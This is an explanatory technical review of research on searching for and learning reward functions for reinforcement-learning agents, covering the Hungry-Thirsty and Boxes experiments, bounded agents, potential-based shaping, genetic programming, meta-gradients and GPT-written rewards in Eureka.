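This search takes a lot of computation. Giving each of 3,240 candidates a single life of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps, and averaging over worlds or trying other settings takes more. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively because they wanted to learn what good reward functions look like. They left efficiency to later work, which has since produced much faster methods.

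### What the search found in the Hungry-Thirsty world

Each of the 3,240 candidate rewards assigns a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four bodily conditions. Singh and colleagues distinguish three classes. A "simple fitness-based" reward has the form [0, 0, c, c], with c positive. A "fitness-based" reward has the form [d, d, c, c], so it can also penalise the agent for being hungry. In the widest class, all four values can differ.

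The best reward function, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], comes from the widest class. Many others also led agents to eat more than the best fitness-based one did, and their lead lasted throughout the lifetime. Singh and colleagues report that the differences are highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵), so they are very unlikely to come from the random choice of worlds, but the p-value does not measure how large they are.

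Singh and colleagues suggest that rewards without the penalty d did so badly because of how the agent learns from them. Adding the same constant to all four numbers doesn't change the best behaviour, so an agent with [0, 0, 1, 1] should end up acting like one with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.95, 0.95], but the two learn differently. All estimates begin near zero, and if α is 0.1, a hungry step with a reward of −0.05 lowers the estimate for the action just taken to about −0.005. Every untried action now looks better, so the agent tries those next. With a reward of zero, tried and untried actions look alike.

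A fitness-based reward can already encourage exploration by penalising hunger. Comparing the winning reward with the best fitness-based one therefore gives a fairer estimate of the benefit of also distinguishing thirst.

### The size of the thirst penalty

Singh and colleagues define the thirst penalty as the reward for being hungry and not thirsty minus the reward for being hungry and thirsty. The penalty is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04 for the winning reward and zero for any fitness-based reward.

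They grouped the 3,240 reward functions by thirst penalty and plotted the best fitness that each group achieved. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive penalty, although the candidates also included negative penalties, which favour being thirsty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a fairly narrow range around that value beat the fitness-based rewards. Since the plot shows only the best member of each group, a designer cannot tell from it how well a typical reward function with a penalty of 0.04 would do.

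A large penalty fails because it makes staying at the water too rewarding. Assume again that food and water are ten moves apart, with no barriers, failed moves or discounting. Under the winning reward, an agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever thirst returns averages about −0.014 per step, while one that travels to the food and turns back when it gets thirsty averages about 0.085. Raising only the second number in the reward benefits both agents, but the one at the water gains more because it spends more of its time hungry and not thirsty. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.23, staying at the water earns more than travelling.

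A smaller penalty could still hold back an agent that has found the water but not yet the food. Drinking already improves its reward, and the agent will discover anything better only if it leaves the water to explore.

The experiment supports this. Singh and colleagues also counted the steps on which agents were not thirsty, and agents with the winning reward fell in the middle of the range. Other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more often, but those agents ate less. In the idealised ten-move world, the agent at the water is free of thirst for about 68,000 of its 75,000 steps but never eats. The travelling agent is free of thirst for only about 43,000 steps but eats almost 15,000 times.

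### Why a thirsty meal earns more

The last two values of the winning reward look wrong because they favor thirst in an agent that has just eaten. The agent gets 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. Singh and colleagues leave the fed conditions out of the thirst penalty because those conditions rarely occur.

The rules of the world are another reason not to read much into these two numbers. An agent is fed and thirsty only when thirst returns as it eats, which happens with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The average reward for a meal is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55. Setting both numbers to 0.55, or using any other pair with the same weighted average, would not change the best behaviour. The search had little basis for choosing among such pairs, so the order of these two numbers could well be an accident.

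The first two numbers are different, because the agent can control how long it stays thirsty while hungry. Someone inspecting a reward function found by search should therefore ask which of its distinctions the agent can act on.

### Boxes that are empty at first

In the Hungry-Thirsty world, a drink can lead to a meal within a few steps. Singh and colleagues built a second world, called Boxes, to test whether a search would also select rewards that encourage an action whose benefit comes much later. It uses the same six-by-six grid, with a box in each of two corners. When the agent opens a closed box, it is half-open for one step and then fully open. Any food inside escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat on the step after opening it. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness and relieves hunger for one step.

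In one version, every closed box contains food throughout the agent's life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it does during that time can raise its fitness directly.

The search covered 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and on the state of the two boxes. Singh and colleagues give the best one for each version:

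| Condition of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

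In both versions, a hungry agent gets more reward when a box is half-open than in any other hungry condition. When food comes late, the difference is 0.04. The best fitness-based reward for that version gives 0.5 for being fed and −0.01 for being hungry, so for the first 10,000 steps the agent gets −0.01 whatever it does and has no more reason to open a box than to do anything else.

With the better reward, the agent spends the first half of its life learning where the boxes are and opening them. When food appears, it starts eating at once, and its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate from then on. The fitness of the agent with the fitness-based reward rises slowly at first, because that agent still has to learn that opening a box leads to food. As in the Hungry-Thirsty world, some reward functions give too much weight to the means. Agents with these rewards keep both boxes open even more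 of the time but do not stop to eat.

The reward for opening boxes has to last through 10,000 steps without food. Singh and colleagues note that a bonus whose influence faded during the first half would not help in the second. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* accordingly lists environments that change over time among the cases where searching for a reward function might be particularly useful.

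The agents with the best reward run back and forth between the boxes, and Singh and colleagues say that this yields more food in most arrangements than waiting at one box. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, disagree and conclude that the agent should stay, because they calculate a probability of 0.684 that an open box will close before the agent could reach the other one. However, the distances they list (5, 7, 10 and 15 moves) give a probability of about 0.57. Their comparison also leaves out the fact that the box the agent leaves has time to close while the agent is away.

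An agent that waits at one box eats every 12 steps on average: ten to wait, one to open the box and one to eat. If moves never fail, an agent that alternates between boxes eats about every 9.5 steps when they are 5 moves apart, every 10.7 at 7 moves, every 12.9 at 10 and every 17.3 at 15. Alternating is therefore better in half of the arrangements, and waiting is better in the rest. Both papers overstate their case, but the evidence that rewarding the agent for opening boxes helps does not depend on which paper is right.

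### What reward carries and what learning adds

The rules about eating, drinking and thirst are the same in every Hungry-Thirsty world, but the locations of the food and water vary among the corners. Singh and colleagues expected the best reward function to capture what is the same in every world, and the agent's learned values to capture what is specific to its own world.

Their results fit this division. The thirst penalty is useful in all 12 worlds, but any particular route to the water is useful in only some of them. They show the policy of just one trained agent, which had learned the corridor between food and water thoroughly but chose mostly at random in parts of the grid it seldom visited.

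Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same reasoning to animals. If food tends to be found in places with certain features, evolution may make those features rewarding, but not a particular location unless generation after generation had fed there. Barto adds that an event comes to give primary reward over evolutionary time because it predicts reproductive success, just as a place acquires learned value because it predicts reward. In the same way, the thirst penalty works as a prediction, made from many simulated lives, that an agent without thirst will eat more.

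Despite the analogy, an agent can fail at its task if learned values simply replace its reward function. In the three-cell corridor, the values of the cells were 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with the food in the last cell. Suppose the agent receives the value of its current cell as reward on every step. It gets 1 for each step beside the food but is sent back to a cell worth 0.81 if it eats, so its best policy is to stay beside the food and never eat. When Dabney and Barto used the optimal values as the reward function in a larger grid with three rooms and a fixed goal, the agent did no better than with random negative rewards. It spent much of its time at one place that was not the goal, apparently because it had found a loop of rewarding states.

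The clean division in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment also results partly from how the experiment was designed. The reward functions could not depend on location, so they could not have encoded a fact about location even if it had been useful. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction in the same world. An evolutionary search that could also use the agent's coordinates found a slightly better reward function than a search limited to hunger and thirst did. Niekum does not describe what the better function exploited, but one possibility is that food and water are always in corners, which is a fact about location that holds in every world.

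### In what sense the drive emerges

Singh and colleagues describe the reward for water as "emergent". They did not specify in advance that thirst was bad. The search covered positive, zero and negative thirst penalties, and compared candidate rewards only by how much their agents ate. It selected a small positive penalty.

Much of the rest came from the designers, who made thirst a variable that the agent could sense and the reward function could use. If the reward could have depended only on hunger, every candidate would have had the form [d, d, c, c], and no search could have produced a primary reward for relief from thirst. Any drive for water would then have had to come from learned value. The designers also wrote the rule that prevents a thirsty agent from eating, and without that rule a thirst penalty would have served no purpose.

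Singh and colleagues drew on their experience with the Boxes world to choose which reward values to try in it. They also set the probability of a box closing to make running between the boxes worthwhile. In a third experiment, where the food moves after every meal, the best reward favoured actions the agent had not taken recently. But the designers had included recency among the inputs because they expected it to help.

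The designers also supply the simulated lives. The search selected a reward for opening empty boxes because food arrived in the second half of every life it scored. If food had never come, all reward functions would have scored zero, and the search would have had no basis for selecting one that rewards opening boxes. An agent may seem to anticipate food it has never encountered because the outer search chose its reward function by comparing lives in which food had come.

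Singh and colleagues originally called the reward for water "extrinsic" and the reward for opening boxes "intrinsic", by analogy with hunger and curiosity in animals. In the longer paper they conclude that the difference is one of degree, depending on how directly the rewarded event leads to fitness, so both are instrumental drives.

The search produces a reward function and an average score, but it doesn't explain why the agent needed the extra reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis look for the explanation in the agent's limitations.

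## Deciding whether the agent needs a reward for means

A perfect learner in the Hungry-Thirsty world would not need a thirst penalty. With the objective alone as its reward, it would drink exactly when drinking helped it eat, and no other reward could raise its score.

Sorg and colleagues describe an agent as a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. The best rule is the one that scores highest on the designer's objective, and it includes how to explore, such as how to look for the water. An agent is *unbounded* if the designer can choose from all possible rules, and pursuing the objective then leads to the best one. A *bounded* agent comes from a smaller set of rules, because it has limited memory, foresight or time, or a weak learning method. That set may not include the best rule, and a different reward may then lead the agent to a better rule than the objective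 does.

The 2010 paper offers the first half of this argument as a conjecture. Sorg's dissertation asserts it outright, which seems fair because it follows almost directly from the definitions. The second half needs evidence because, as Sorg notes, an agent that is bad at maximising the objective will usually be bad at maximising other rewards too. A different reward helps only if this agent can follow it more easily and doing so also serves the objective.

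### An agent that cannot plan far enough

Sorg and colleagues first tested a limit on planning. Their world is a three-by-three grid whose rows are corridors, joined only at the left. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The designer judges the agent by how many worms it eats. In this version, the agent can see where the worm is.

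The agent builds a model of the world by counting what follows each action. It then looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. From the worst position, it has to look eight steps ahead to find any reward. An agent that looks only three steps ahead will often predict zero reward for every action, and then it moves at random.

The candidate rewards had two parts:

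r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second part is zero if the agent took the action one step ago and approaches 1 as c grows. Even an agent with little foresight can always find some of this reward nearby, and collecting it makes the agent sweep the grid systematically.

The researchers searched for the best weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. An agent with a depth of 0 acts at random whatever its reward. At a depth of 8 or more, the bare objective produced the best possible behaviour. At depths from 1 to 7, the reward found by the search did better than the bare objective, and in some cases it improved behaviour at least as much as two extra steps of planning. With five actions, two extra steps multiply the branches of a full search tree by 25, so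 a designer short of computing power might well prefer to change the reward.

### An agent that cannot see its food

Singh and colleagues report a harder version, the Foraging experiment, in which the agent sees the worm only when they are in the same cell. The agent can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model is wrong because it predicts what happens next from the current observation alone. The agent's past also matters, since a corridor that it has just found empty will still be empty.

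| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Across 200 sampled worlds, the agent with the fitness-based reward ate an average of about one worm in its life, far fewer than an agent that moved at random.

Singh and colleagues explain that the model "hallucinates" food in places where the agent has found it before. Suppose the agent finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. It has found a worm one time out of one on entering that cell, so its model puts the probability of finding one there at 1. Each time the agent steps out and back and finds nothing, the estimate falls, first to a half, then to a third, and so on, but never to zero. The other corridors look worse because the agent has either found nothing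 there or never tried them, and its model treats untried actions as having no effect. But the next worm is in one of those corridors and stays there until the agent eats it, so the top corridor stays empty as long as the agent keeps checking it.

The best reward makes the agent leave its current location. Eating gives a reward of 0.147, while an action the agent last took two steps ago gives 0.49 and one it last took ten steps ago gives 0.89. The agent therefore soon gets more reward by going somewhere else, whatever its model predicts about worms. The weight on eating still has to be positive, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to eat a worm when it reached one.

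This reward depends on an internal state, which is held in the agent's memory and is not a property of the corridors or the food. A quantity builds up for each action the agent has not taken lately, much as thirst tends to build up after a drink.

The comparison with 1.09 worms exaggerates the reward's benefit. The planning agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it can get stuck repeating poor actions, and neither paper tests the fitness-based reward with an occasional random action added. The random agent is a fairer baseline, and the best reward led to almost seven times as many worms as that agent got.

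Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal. It ate a worm every 8.7 steps on average, which would be about 1,150 worms in 10,000 steps. A designer who can give the agent this memory should do so before adding a reward for means.

### Limits in the agent's model

Agents with other limits need other rewards. In a world called Dark Room, the agent's location sensor cannot distinguish between two neighbouring dark cells. With the bare objective, the agent keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. In Windy World, a fan usually blows the agent away from the worm. The agent keeps trying to push past the fan because, in its model, the effect of a move does not depend on where the worm is.

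In both worlds, the reward could depend on eating, on how wrong the agent's recent predictions had been, and on a bonus for rarely tried actions, which shrinks with experience. The best rewards gave eating a weight of 0.27 in Dark Room and 0.22 in Windy World, and prediction error a weight of about −0.97 in both. The bonus was small, about 0.05, but the agent needs it because every model is bad at first, and an agent that only avoided errors might never learn. The penalty for prediction error makes the agent take a longer route, and Sorg compares it to anxiety.

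The following table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps:

| World | Random behaviour | Bare objective | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark Room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Windy World | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm is the one with a memory. For the other two worlds it is the best agent that avoids the trouble spot. (The hidden-worm reward has the same weights as in the Foraging experiment, where it yielded only about 41 worms per 1,000 steps. Neither paper explains the difference.)

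The rewards for the last two worlds also worked when the researchers swapped them. The Dark Room reward yielded 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in Windy World, and the Windy World reward yielded 89.6 in Dark Room. This makes sense because the penalty depends on the agent's errors, not on dark rooms or fans. But this was a small test, with the same agent in two similar grids.

Sorg and colleagues showed that changing the reward helped their agents, but not that this was better than every other use of the same effort, such as improving the agents themselves. They kept most of the agents' settings fixed because finding the best agent that the available computing power can run is usually intractable.

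The planning experiment and a last experiment with Acrobot each answer part of this objection. Acrobot is a standard task in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The designer wants the arm to succeed 50 times in as few steps as possible. A Q-learning agent divided the arm's angles and speeds into bins, and the researchers varied the bin size. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every bin size except the coarsest. From many starting points, improving the reward helped more than adjusting the bin size.

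In the Boxes world, the main limit is the length of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues say that a simple fitness-based reward would lead to the best policy if the agent had enough time, a stable environment and a learning method that is guaranteed to converge. But fitness is measured over the agent's whole life, including the slow start. The Hungry-Thirsty agent uses the same learning method, so the same explanation probably applies to its thirst penalty.

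### Shaping, and an agent it cannot help

If an agent merely learns too slowly, the designer can give it extra reward without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show how. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. On every step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives an additional reward:

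F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They prove that a policy is best with this addition exactly when it is best without it. The same cancellation that makes homeostatic reward amount to regulation leaves only −Φ(s₀) here, where s₀ is the starting state, which does not depend on the policy. Conversely, any added reward that does not have this form changes the best behaviour in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment can safely add only rewards of this form.

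A potential can encourage drinking. Suppose the potential Φ is −1 when the agent is thirsty and 0 when it is not, and γ is 0.99. The agent then receives a reward of −0.99 for becoming thirsty, 0.01 for each further thirsty step, and 1 for drinking. If it drinks on the step after it becomes thirsty, the discounted total is −0.99 + 0.99 × 1 = 0. If it waits, the total is still zero. The agent cannot gain by staying at the water, however large the potential, whereas a large thirst penalty made staying the better policy.

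Sorg recounts what can happen without the cancellation. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a small bonus for riding towards it. Unless they also penalised the agent for riding away from the goal, it rode in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping learns just as it would without shaping if the potential were added to its initial Q-values. Shaping therefore works like a first guess about which states are good, and experience later corrects that guess.

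That does not help the agent with the hidden worm, because it recalculates its values at every step until they settle, so a first guess has no lasting effect. It already follows the best policy for the fitness-based reward according to its model. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including the wrong ones in that model, so if the designer added a potential based on what the agent observes, the agent would still go back to the same empty corridor. It needs a reward that changes which behaviour is best according to its model.

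Sorg shows that shaping can fully compensate for a limit on planning depth. If an agent looks H steps ahead, the rewards that shaping adds along a path sum to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), where s_H is the last state it considers. If Φ is the true value of each state, the first term accounts for all the reward beyond the agent's horizon. But a designer who knew the true values would already have solved the problem.

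Shaping is also less effective when the planner relies on random samples, because errors then arise all along the path, while the total reward that shaping adds depends only on the path's two ends. Sorg tested such planners in five-by-five mazes with eight pits. Agents with freely adjusted rewards did better than agents with adjusted potentials, and came close to the best possible behaviour.

### The argument from evolution

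Economists have made a similar argument about people. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why evolution would give humans motives that seem dysfunctional. Their main example is that people's utility can depend on options they notice but do not choose, as when a cake on the table bothers someone who has decided not to eat it.

Singh and colleagues quote a passage about a person who fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world. According to the passage, evolution would do best to give this person the single goal of having as many descendants as possible. For anyone with a less than perfect understanding, there is "evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions", such as eating and having sex.

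Sorg illustrates the idea with snakes. Many people remain afraid of a snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. Though it looks irrational, this general fear compensates for people's imperfect ability to tell snakes apart. Someone who finds out by experience that a snake is dangerous may not survive.

Sorg and colleagues say that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the objective. Samuelson and Swinkels go further and say that, for someone with full understanding, a utility function that puts weight on intermediate actions is strictly worse. The two claims are compatible because a search for a reward can always fall back on the bare objective if it is among the options, whereas a person who values eating for its own sake will sometimes eat when something else would have served fitness better. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument is theoretical, so we can't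 tell from it how large the loss would be.

### "What", not "how"

A reward for means seems to break the rule in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook that reward should specify what an agent should achieve, not how. Barto also co-wrote the paper on the Foraging experiment. The rule guards against an agent collecting the reward for a subgoal without ever reaching the goal, as happened with the bicycle.

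Singh and colleagues accept the rule as good advice for a designer who writes knowledge into a reward by hand. They reply that rewards containing such knowledge exist and can greatly increase fitness, but that finding theirs took an extensive search. The search matters because it would reject a reward that made the agent ride in circles, but it can catch only faults that show up in the simulated lives.

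Their reply does not show that the reward is the best place for knowledge about how to do a task. The designer can also put it into the agent's initial estimates, its model or its memory, without changing what the agent is trying to achieve. In the hidden-worm world, memory helped the agent more than the best reward did. The textbook rule is still a sensible default, which the designer can set aside when these alternatives are unavailable or impractical.

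### Choosing among three rewards

The designer can use the bare objective, add shaping to it, or use a reward that changes which behaviour is best. One way to choose is to run the agent on the bare objective for much more time than it will have in use.

If an agent rewarded only for the designer's objective learns to behave well soon enough, it doesn't need a reward for means. The designer doesn't have to search for a reward function, and the reward can't differ from what the designer wants. Some learning algorithms even perform best with this reward.

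If the agent learns to behave well but takes a long time, shaping is the safer remedy. This is probably true in the Hungry-Thirsty world, where the agent observes everything that matters and Q-learning should eventually find the best policy. Shaping with a potential that is higher when the agent is not thirsty might therefore replace the thirst penalty without making it worthwhile to stay at the water. But the designer has to choose the potential well, because a bad one can slow learning down. Singh and colleagues did not compare shaping with the thirst penalty.

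Shaping may not be enough if the agent settles into poor behaviour no matter how long it runs, as the hidden-worm agent does. The designer then has to improve the agent or change its objective. Changing the objective can also be better when the agent's life is too short for it to learn the best behaviour, even with help. A new objective can produce large gains, but the designer has to search for it and loses the guarantee that the behaviour that best meets the agent's objective also best meets the designer's.

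This choice stops being right as the learner improves, because the benefit of a changed objective shrinks, as it did with deeper planning, while the distortion remains. In Sorg's world of worms and fish, the best reward for lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, although the designer valued fish more. An agent with 50,000 steps, given the same reward, would learn to avoid fish.

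A better planner could also do worse with the reward from the Foraging experiment. The grid's nine cells and the agent's five actions make 45 combinations. A tour that uses each combination once, including walking into walls, earns about 0.97 per step and finds about two worms. The quickest search for worms repeats its moves more often and earns at most 0.96 per step, but finds about five worms in the same time. An agent with perfect memory and foresight would therefore choose the tour under this reward and the search under the bare objective.

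A designer who upgrades the learner should therefore repeat the search, or at least retest it with the objective alone. Rewards that fade on their own need less attention. The bonus for rarely tried actions in Dark Room shrinks as the agent gains experience, but a thirst penalty stays the same until someone changes it.

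## Learning reward functions automatically

Each number added to a reward function multiplies the number of candidates an exhaustive search must test. If each number can take ten values, four numbers give 10,000 candidates and eight give 100 million. In one version of the worm-hunting grid, Sorg uses a reward with a separate number for each of 324 combinations of observation and action. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be more than 10⁹⁷ candidates.

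The methods that replace exhaustive search keep its two levels. The outer process still scores reward functions by the designer's objective, but it now uses the results of earlier candidates to choose the next one.

### Breeding reward programs

Niekum searched over small computer programs that take the agent's state as input and output a reward. The search used genetic programming, which starts with random programs, tests them, and builds each new generation by altering and recombining the better ones. It scored each program by how much Hungry-Thirsty agents ate when they learned from its rewards, so it had to simulate at least one agent's lifetime for every program in every generation.

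In one run, the programs received only the agent's hunger and thirst. With two yes-or-no inputs, a program amounts to four numbers, as in the original search, but here the numbers can take any value. The evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search, and Niekum attributes this to the finer choice of values. The paper does not include the evolved program, but the program very likely penalises thirst, since every reward that beat the best fitness-based one in the exhaustive search did so.

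Niekum also tested whether evolution could cope with irrelevant information by adding two or four random integers as inputs. This slowed progress only a little. Adding the agent's coordinates led to a slightly better reward and slowed the search only until about the tenth generation. A designer can apparently give the search more variables than it needs, at least in a grid this small.

However, evolution uses each life inefficiently, because a life of 75,000 steps yields only a single score, which doesn't show which part of the program to change.

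### Tracing a reward's effect through a life

Dabney and Barto get more information from each of the agent's lifetimes by using its learning rule. A reward changes the agent's estimates, which change its choices, which change how much it eats. If each step is a smooth formula, they can use calculus to find how a small change in any reward affects the total eaten.

Suppose an agent estimates that two actions are equally valuable and chooses between them with the softmax rule, which turns the estimates into probabilities. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and the rule's temperature, which sets how random the choices are, be 1. Raising the reward for one action by 0.1 raises its estimate by 0.05 at the next update. The probability of choosing it then rises from 50% to about 51.25%. That shift affects where the agent goes, what it learns there and what it does next. The method adds up these effects,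 working back from the last step of a recorded life to the first. It can then calculate from that one life how to adjust every number in the reward at once.

In the Hungry-Thirsty world, Dabney and Barto started from random rewards between −0.1 and 0. After more than 100 rounds, which took minutes, the learned reward was much better than the random ones and almost as good as the one that Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustive search. But a simple handwritten reward, which gave 1 when the agent stopped being hungry and −0.1 otherwise, also did slightly better than the learned one. Dabney and Barto do not give the values of the learned reward, so the experiment is no evidence of a drive for water.

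Results were better in the Boxes world, where the learned reward scored 13,833, against 13,374 for the best reward found by exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple handwritten reward. These must be totals over the 30 test worlds, because a life had only 10,000 steps. They work out at about 461, 446 and 395 meals per life. Performance varied widely between worlds. Agents with the learned reward ate early and often in some but failed to learn in others. The outer process was maximising total meals, so it could select a reward that failed in some worlds if it produced enough extra meals in the rest.

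This method cannot improve the reward if the agent never eats during its life. Agents with random rewards rarely eat in the Hungry-Thirsty world, so after a life without food Dabney and Barto took a random step instead, weighted towards the actions that the agent had repeated most. The method can also get stuck at a reward that no small change improves, and the calculated effects tend to explode or vanish as they pass back through thousands of steps.

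### Adjusting the reward while the agent lives

Sorg's method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design, learns a reward function within a single lifetime of the agent. It applies to agents that plan ahead with a model of the world. Such an agent computes its behaviour from its reward function, so changing the function's parameters changes how the agent behaves. The method adjusts these parameters while the agent acts, using the designer's objective as feedback.

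The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the agent has just eaten and how long it has been away from a place. The weights form a list β. The method also keeps a list z, with one entry per weight, which records how recent choices depended on the weights. It starts with z at zero and repeats these steps:

1. Plan H steps ahead using the current reward. This gives a score Q(a) for each action a, and a gradient ∇Q(a), which lists how much the score would change with each weight.
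2. Pick an action at random, with the probability μ(a) of each action proportional to e^(τQ(a)). A higher τ makes the choice less random.
3. Take the action and observe r, the designer's own reward for that step, such as 1 for a worm.
4. Update the record of recent choices: z ← ξz + τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)], where the sum is over all actions b and ξ is a number below 1 that makes old choices fade.
5. Update the weights: β ← β + α(rz − λβ), where α is the learning rate and λ keeps the weights from growing without limit.
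6. Update the agent's memory, for instance of where it has been, and return to step 1.

Suppose one weight sets the reward for going to neglected places, and only one of the agent's two available actions leads to such a place. Raising the weight by 1 raises that action's score by 1 and leaves the other's unchanged. If the two actions are equally likely and τ is 1, taking the action that leads there adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the weight's entry in z. The agent eats a worm two steps later. With ξ at 0.9, the entry has decayed to 0.405, so with α at 0.01 and λ at 0 the weight rises by about 0.004. If the agent had taken the other action and eaten a worm two steps later, the weight would have fallen by the same amount.

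The extra calculation resembles planning, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the table of 324 numbers is manageable. Sorg proves that the method converges under certain conditions, typically to a local optimum, which may not be the best reward.

Sorg tested it in a grid where the agent could see the worm and had to plan seven steps ahead to account fully for the objective. Agents that planned that far again had nothing to gain from a different reward. Those that planned fewer steps started with the objective alone as their reward and improved on it within 5,000 steps. With the 324-number table, they all approached the best possible behaviour, however few steps they planned. A compact reward based on neglected places helped agents that planned four to six steps ahead learn faster, but left those that planned the fewest steps below the optimum.

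When the worm was hidden, the table helped little because it did not depend on the past, whereas the compact reward raised the score at every planning depth. The gain probably came from a learned drive to revisit neglected places, like the one in the Foraging experiment.

In another test, Sorg gave the agent a model of the grid with the internal walls missing. Learning took more than ten times as long, but agents with the 324-number table still ended up behaving optimally. Sorg explains why such a recovery is possible. Let C(o, a) be any scores at all for the actions a after each observation o, and let T be the agent's model. An agent that plans indefinitely far ahead will arrive at exactly those scores if its reward is

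R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′|o, a) max C(o′, a′)

where the sum is over the observations o′ that could come next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available then. The reward subtracts in advance whatever the planner is going to add, so the model's errors cancel out.

A reward this flexible can produce any behaviour, which makes it hard to interpret. A high reward for entering a corridor might reflect something about corridors, or it might only compensate for a wall missing from the model. The four numbers in the Hungry-Thirsty reward are easier to interpret because they can represent so little.

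### A neural network as the reward function

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, made the reward function a neural network that takes the agent's whole history as input. Each agent starts with a random policy and has a simulated life of many short episodes. It learns only from the network's rewards, while an outer process adjusts the network to increase the task reward that the agent collects over its life.

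The adjustment follows a *meta-gradient*, which is the slope of the final result with respect to a setting of the learning process. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and η for the network's, it is the average of

G × ∇_θ log π(a|s) × ∇_η θ

Here G is the task reward still to come in the agent's life. The middle factor is the direction of policy change that makes the action just taken more likely. The last factor is how much a small change to the reward network would have changed the policy's parameters. The reward network therefore moves towards rewards that would have taught the agent to favour the actions that led to high task reward.

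An agent's life can include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace in full. Zheng and colleagues trace only a limited number and train a second network to estimate the task reward the agent will earn in the rest of its life.

Their Key-Box experiment closely resembles the Hungry-Thirsty world. The agent has to pick up a key before it can open one of three boxes, and the task gives no reward for the key itself. The positions of the agent, the key and the boxes change in every episode, so there are more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward performed almost as well as a nearly optimal strategy designed by hand. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network had learned that the agent needs the key, which was true in every life. Among the gradient methods, this is the clearest case of a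 drive for a means to a goal emerging without the designer writing that drive in.

Other learned rewards depended on what had happened so far. In one experiment, a goal was hidden in a group of rooms and stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The network rewarded visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and afterwards rewarded going straight back to it. A standard novelty bonus, by contrast, kept drawing agents away from a goal they had already found.

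In another experiment, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent for choosing the object that was still better. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly after the swap.

The learned reward had an unfair advantage over the task reward because it was trained over many earlier lives. RL² is a fairer comparison, since it also uses earlier lives, in its case to train a policy that adapts during each new one. RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents could already navigate at the start of each new life.

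The learned reward had an advantage when the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls, swapping left with right and up with down. The reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there, while RL² did poorly. The reward also helped agents that could move diagonally and agents that used Q-learning instead of the method used to train the network.

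### Rewards written by language models

In large projects, people have usually been the outer process. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how Sony's team trained an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded progress around the track, but the agent could collect plenty of reward by following a fast opponent without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. OpenAI's team trained agents for the video game Dota with a weighted mix of signals chosen by experts, and adjusted the mix a handful of times. When they based the reward only on wins and losses, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway through.

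Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions. Given a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates as short programs. Eureka trained an agent with each one and scored the agent on a separate measure of success. It then gave GPT-4 the best program, along with a written summary of how the score and each term of the reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions. Five rounds took 80 training runs.

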